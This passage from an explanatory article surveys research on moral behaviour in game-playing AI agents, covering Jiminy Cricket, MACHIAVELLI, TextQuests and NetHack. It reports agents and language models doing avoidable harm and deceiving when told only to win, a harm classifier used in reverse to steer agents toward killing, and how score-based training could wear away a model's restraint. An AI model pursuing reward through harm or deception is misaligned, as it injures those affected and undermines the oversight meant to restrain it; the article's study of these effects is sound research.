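Whether the lost points matter depends on what the agent would have had to do to earn them. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe an achievement called "Kill a Wish", which requires the player to be very mean to a child. An agent that has learned to act morally should not earn it. In another game, a detective has to trespass to uncover the truth, and many people would accept that.

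Banning harmful acts one at a time can also cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose a prisoner can escape by stealing a key, which counts as a harm of 2. Without the key, the prisoner will have to injure two guards, which counts as 4. A conscience that assesses only the next act blocks the theft, so the prisoner ends up fighting the guards.

In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) address this by training a second network to predict how much immorality will follow from an action, including later acts. They combine it with the kind of adjustable penalty used to enforce a cap on harms. The agent can then accept a small wrong to avoid a larger one, if the total stays within the limit.

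In Li and colleagues' experiments on Jiminy Cricket, this agent reached a compromise between avoiding immoral actions and scoring well. But they trained the second network on the game's human labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues had reserved for evaluation. Developers would rarely have such labels. If the labels came from a judge as unreliable as RoBERTa instead, the network's predictions would add up many mistaken judgements, so the method might perform much worse.

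### Harm that only context reveals

In Ballyhoo, a game set in a circus, a guard takes off his sunglasses and reveals a scar across both eye sockets. If the player then types "get glasses", the game refuses because this would be "blind theft", and the label records a wrong of degree 1. RoBERTa would receive only the sentence "I get glasses."

Li and colleagues give a similar example from Zork I. The player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jewelled egg inside, and the agent chooses "drop nest". The action is again labelled as harm to others, but dropping a nest sounds harmless if the judge isn't given the player's location.

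Delphi's input includes the last two descriptions as well as the command, which should help in both cases. Those descriptions wouldn't help with a promise made fifty turns earlier, or with an order that becomes cruel only because of what the player has since learned.

The labels also reflect only limited context. In Jiminy Cricket, breaking into a house is always labelled bad, because the label is attached to a line of code. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the label about whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but chose exactly the same label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time.

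The perfect labels in the earlier tables are therefore perfect only by the annotators' standard. An agent could follow them without a mistake and still do things that many people would call wrong after reading the whole scene.

Some games make the problem harder by design. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) discusses Papers, Please, in which the player is an immigration officer who checks documents to earn money for a family. Letting in a spy has no immediate consequence, but several such decisions later help determine the country's fate. No label on "approve entry" could express what is at stake. Refusing a bribe may also leave the officer's family hungry. The paper proposes training agents in such games so that they can develop virtues through repeated choices, but it reports no trained agent.

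### Whose judgement the agent learns

*Goofus and Gallant* teaches what counted as good behaviour for children in a Western society when the comics appeared. Al Nahian and colleagues say that these norms aren't universal and that some may be out of date. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in Delphi's training data, the games and the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on several ethical traditions, but most of the thinkers they cite are Western.

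People within one group disagree as well. The crowdworkers who rated the Jiminy Cricket scenes agreed on whether a scene was good or bad in 83% of comparisons. Because most scenes were probably bad, much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

One response is to replace the model that judges the agent's behaviour. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that their method would work with a model trained on another society's stories, although suitable collections are rare. Another response is to learn from the people the agent is supposed to serve. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues propose a method that learns personal values from a small amount of human feedback. The ease of replacing the judging model also makes it easy to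 misuse, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn that reversing its output would produce an agent that seeks out norm-breaking behaviour.

### What came after the built-in conscience

Later designs separate moral learning from learning the game. Shi, Fang and colleagues, in *Stay Moral and Explore*, alternate between the two during training, with the moral part as a module that can be added to an agent. Mujtaba and colleagues go further and leave the trained agent unchanged. They steer it while it plays, by mixing two sets of probabilities:

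$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

P_RL(a) is the probability that the trained agent would choose action a. P_attribute(a) comes from a classifier for a particular kind of harm, such as killing, and is higher for actions that avoid it. The setting α determines how much influence the classifier has. A developer can change α, or switch to a classifier for another kind of harm, without retraining the agent.

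At α = 0.5, this mixing is much weaker than the ban in Jiminy Cricket. If the agent would attack with a probability of 0.9, the mixture still gives the attack a probability of at least 0.45, whatever the classifier's output. On the ten MACHIAVELLI games, an agent steered away from killing at this setting scored 101 for killing, about the same as the agent with the built-in conscience. When the researchers steered the agent away from deception, its deception score fell further, to 79 instead of 98. But with steering, the agent earned only about half as many points as it did without.

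At α = 1, the classifier makes every choice. Killing fell to 50 when killing was the target, and deception fell to 65 when deception was the target. The agents averaged 11.9 points, about the same as random play, because their choices no longer depended on the game. Steering against one harm did little to reduce the others, and total violations averaged 95 across the agents steered against different harms.

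When a language model plays the game, a developer can give it moral instructions in words instead of training a separate judge.

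## Do game agents that are language models still need such a reward?

A language model that plays from a prompt may not need a separate reward to leave NetHack's kitten alone. A model trained on the game's score probably does need one, because the game gives every kind of agent the same points for killing the kitten.

A language model can play a game through a program that repeatedly describes the situation in text and carries out the model's reply as an action. This requires no training on the game, so the model may never have received a reward for points. Its training data also includes a great deal of human writing about cruelty and pets. Most current models would presumably answer no if asked whether a player should kill a friendly kitten for 16 points. But a model that gives the right answer may still act differently in the middle of a game, when its prompt includes an instruction to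 win.

### Instructing the player to be good

Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in MACHIAVELLI, their collection of choose-your-own-adventure games. Swoboda and Lauwaert compare three versions of the GPT-4 player, all of which reasoned in writing before choosing. The first had only the game's achievements as its goal. The second was also told to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy for power. The third was given the same instruction and told not to care about achievements.

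With the instruction added, GPT-4 behaved better in 12 of the 13 categories of violation and slightly worse in deception. The version that ignored achievements behaved best overall. Swoboda and Lauwaert report the direction of these results but not their size. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a sharp trade-off in GPT-4 between behaving ethically and reaching its goals.

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the games with a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In their results, random play scores 100 in each category of harm:

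| Measure | Random play | Llama 2, told to win | Llama 2, told to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points | 12.0 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| All violations | 100 | 104 | 97 |
| Killing | 100 | 81 | 77 |
| Stealing | 100 | 91 | 80 |
| Spying | 100 | 105 | 112 |
| Deception | 100 | 107 | 108 |

The instruction lowered total violations by about 6%. Even without it, Llama 2 killed less than a random player, which might be a sign that some human-like judgement influenced its actions. However, the model earned hardly more points than random play, so its results can't show whether such judgement persists when harm is the way to win. The prompts weaken the comparison further, because the researchers describe the moral instruction as an addition, but the prompt they print leaves out the list of achievements and asks only which action best fits the good behaviour. Llama 2 earned almost the same points with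 the list as without it, so it probably wasn't pursuing the achievements effectively in either case.

Both models deceived slightly more when prompted not to lie and to be kind. The benchmark counts white lies as deception, so some of the extra lies may have been polite ones. Chance could also explain differences this small.

Mujtaba and colleagues also had Llama 2 reason about each action before choosing, but those versions behaved somewhat worse than the plain one. The researchers suspect that their prompts or the model's small size caused this.

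### When the prompt mentions only winning

A fairer test of a model's own judgement uses a capable player and gives it no moral instruction. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) came close to this, using the 25 Infocom adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues had labelled for harm. Its system prompt includes the instruction "Your goal is to finish the game" and the maximum score, but doesn't mention right or wrong.

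Each model played every game for up to 500 steps, once without help and once with the official hint booklets. It could see the whole history of the game and return to any earlier point. Progress is the percentage of essential puzzles and milestones that the model reached, because the games' own points often reward exploration instead of advancing the story. Harm is the total severity of the model's harmful acts, averaged over the games. These are six of the 22 models:

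| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.7% | 16.6% | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5% | 19.7% | 8.3 | 9.0 |

No model finished a game without hints, and GPT-5 finished five with them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the progress figures will be more out of date than the questions about harm.

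Some harm is unavoidable in these games. Hendrycks and colleagues' expert walkthroughs, which complete every game, had an average harm score of 14.12. GPT-5 did more harm than that while getting little more than a third of the way through. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the walkthrough figure counts only harm to others and Phan and colleagues don't say whether theirs does. Even so, the models probably did some harm that the story didn't require.

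Grok 4 and o3 made almost equal progress, yet Grok 4 did over 60% more harm without hints and over 80% more with them. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm. Across all 22 models, the correlation between progress and harm without hints was about 0.5, so more capable models tended to do more harm, but capability explains only part of the difference in harm between them.

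Phan and colleagues also let five models continue to 800 steps, an increase of 60%. In the setting without hints, average progress across the five rose by 14% and average harm by 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stands out, as its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8 while its progress rose from 23.2% to 25.4%. Each model had only one run per setting, so a few bad games could explain that jump. But the older agents on these games also kept doing harm after their progress had slowed. A stuck player may start trying anything, including attacking people and taking their things.

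Being able to return to an earlier point in the game may encourage harmful acts. A person who has saved the game can hit a character to see what happens and then undo it. Phan and colleagues add up the harmful acts an agent takes, so an act that the model later undid presumably still counts. Some of the harm they count may therefore come from experiments that the model meant to undo.

These results show that a model's general sense of right and wrong doesn't prevent harm when the model is told only to win. Phan and colleagues didn't try adding an instruction to avoid harm, so the results don't show how much that would help.

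### Correcting the choice as the agent makes it

A developer who doesn't trust the player to follow an instruction can add a second model to steer it. The method of Mujtaba and colleagues does this by mixing the agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier for one kind of harm. They tested it only on agents trained by reinforcement learning. But the method needs only a probability for each action on the list, which many language models could supply.

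The classifiers found most harmful choices in games they hadn't trained on, with an average recall of about 90%. They also flagged many harmless choices, because harmful ones are rare. The data contain roughly 100 positive examples of killing and nearly 20,000 negative ones. The classifier caught 94% of the killings, but its reported accuracy scores imply that only about 11% of the choices it flagged involved killing. An agent that follows such a classifier also avoids many harmless actions, which may be one reason why steering lowered scores so much.

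Steering against one harm can also push the agent towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, and vice versa. They think this is because the games are often written to offer lying as a milder alternative to violence.

The researchers then used the method in reverse, steering agents towards harm after they had learned restraint from a conscience during training. When the classifier had 80% of the influence, the score for killing rose from 102 to 163 and the score for deception from 98 to 162. Agents trained only on points had scored 162 for killing and 142 for deception. The learned restraint failed without any retraining, but only under deliberate steering.

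Newer work also places oversight outside the agent playing the game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses overseers to score each available action. In one MACHIAVELLI game, its method cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% while keeping 76% of the reward.

### Language models that train on NetHack's score

None of the language models described so far trained on the games they played. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues trained language models on NetHack, using the increase in the game's score as the reward. They studied whether a language model plays better when it can call ready-made routines, or skills, instead of choosing every keypress. Martin Klissarov, the first author of Motif, is a co-author.

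The researchers wrote 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level, opening doors and fighting a nearby monster. They compared agents that could use only single commands, only skills, or both. Without any training, 14 language models averaged 84 points with single commands and 318 with skills. GPT-5 did best, scoring 1,279 points and reaching an average depth of between five and six levels when it used skills.

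For the training experiments, they used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion. The learning algorithm was PPO, as in Motif. Average scores rose sharply:

| Model | Actions available | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single commands | 22 | 203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 79 | 477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skills | 178 | 550 |
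| Qwen 3.5 4B | Single commands | 36 | 335 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Both | 92 | 613 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Skills | 216 | 675 |

Models that first learned to imitate a larger model's games reached even higher scores, 831 and 1,016, when they were then trained on the game score.

The agents played a valkyrie, a strong fighter. The researchers kept the starting pet in the game but don't report what happened to it. They measured performance by score, depth reached and an estimate of progress based on dungeon and experience levels. None of these measures falls when the pet dies, and the experience gained from killing it counts towards both the score and the progress estimate.

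The agents with single commands could attack their pets, because they could kick and the environment let them answer the game's yes-or-no questions freely. Whether agents restricted to skills could do the same depends on the skills' code. Their list includes a skill that answers "yes" and another that kicks doors open, but the paper doesn't specify whether the fighting skill ever targets a pet. If it attacks only hostile monsters, the programmer's code protects the pet regardless of the language model's judgement.

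The scores put an upper limit on how often the weakest untrained models killed their pets. Killing a starting pet earns at least 16 points, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged only 0.41 points with single commands, so it can have killed its pet in at most about 3% of games. That is far below the 33.4% for Motif's agents, but a model that earns almost no points is barely playing, and it may simply have been too incompetent to kill its pet. The trained agents averaged hundreds of points, so their scores set no useful limit.

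In one game, GPT-5 gave up points without an instruction to do so. It had entered a closed vault, and a guard demanded that it drop its gold. None of its skills could do this, so after some unproductive attempts it dropped all 650 pieces with single commands and followed the corridor out. NetHack counts a point for each piece of gold, so GPT-5 probably lost several hundred points by obeying. Leaving the vault was also good strategy, and the researchers selected this example to illustrate something else, but it still shows a capable model looking beyond immediate points. The agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score failed to do this.

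Pokémon would be another natural game for studying the treatment of companions, since the player leads a team of creatures into battle. Phan and colleagues mention that Claude and Gemini have played it, but they discuss the memory aids and navigation tools those models relied on, not how the creatures fared. The game would also need its own standard of harm, because a Pokémon that loses a fight faints and can recover, whereas a dead kitten in NetHack is normally gone for good.

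### Would training on the score wear the judgement away?

Relying on the model and a plain instruction makes the most sense when the model doesn't train on the game. GPT-4 improved in nearly every category when prompted to behave well. Protecting a kitten is also a much simpler request than being a good person throughout a novel-length story, since the game names the victim and requires confirmation before the attack. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, and the developer can change it without training anything.

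Once an agent is trained on the score, an instruction becomes one more part of its input. Suppose the prompt includes "Do not harm your pet" but the reward is still the increase in score. An agent that obeys scores 16 points less than one that disobeys, so training favours disobeying. Repeating the instruction in every prompt wouldn't help, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent follows it.

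Developers often add a penalty to keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. For a single yes-or-no decision, the best probability p of answering "yes" is then given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,g/\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of answering "yes" and g is the gain in reward from doing so. Suppose the original model would confirm an attack on its kitten 1% of the time and the gain is 16 points. The optimal probability after training is about 5% if β is 10, about 36% if β is 4, and almost 100% if β is 1. The penalty protects the kitten only if it is large compared with the gain, and a penalty that large would also slow the agent's learning of everything else.

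Cupiał and colleagues set β to zero. Nothing in their reward held the models to their original behaviour, whether towards pets or anything else.

However, an agent can learn to collect the points only if it sometimes tries the attack. An agent that begins with random keypresses will kick its pet and confirm the attack by accident. A language model that rates the attack as pointless or cruel may almost never try it. The training runs were also short. According to the published settings, the model made at most about 1.1 million decisions in each, compared with 2 billion steps in Motif's experiments. If a game takes 500 decisions and the model kills its pet in one game out of 1,000 (both invented figures), it would do so about twice in the whole run, which is probably too few times to establish a habit. The model might well finish such training without learning to kill its pet, but a longer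 run would give it more chances to collect the points.

Some evidence suggests that training on NetHack's score can damage abilities the score doesn't reward. Cupiał and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on seven smaller tasks before and after such training. With skills, its average success rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8%, but it became worse at a task that requires finding a wand and killing a minotaur with it. This was a loss of competence, and moral judgement might withstand the training better or worse.

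Results from the agents trained on points in MACHIAVELLI don't settle the question either, because those agents learned to choose actions from scratch. The results show what a reward for points teaches an agent that starts without scruples, but not how quickly a model that has scruples would lose them.

Training on the score therefore rewards a language model for abandoning its judgement, but no published result shows one learning to kill its pet. To remove that incentive, a developer could keep an unchanged copy of the original model and use its judgements of events as a reward during training. This would be Motif's method with the reward coming from an earlier version of the player itself. The penalty for killing the pet would still have to be larger than the points for the kill.
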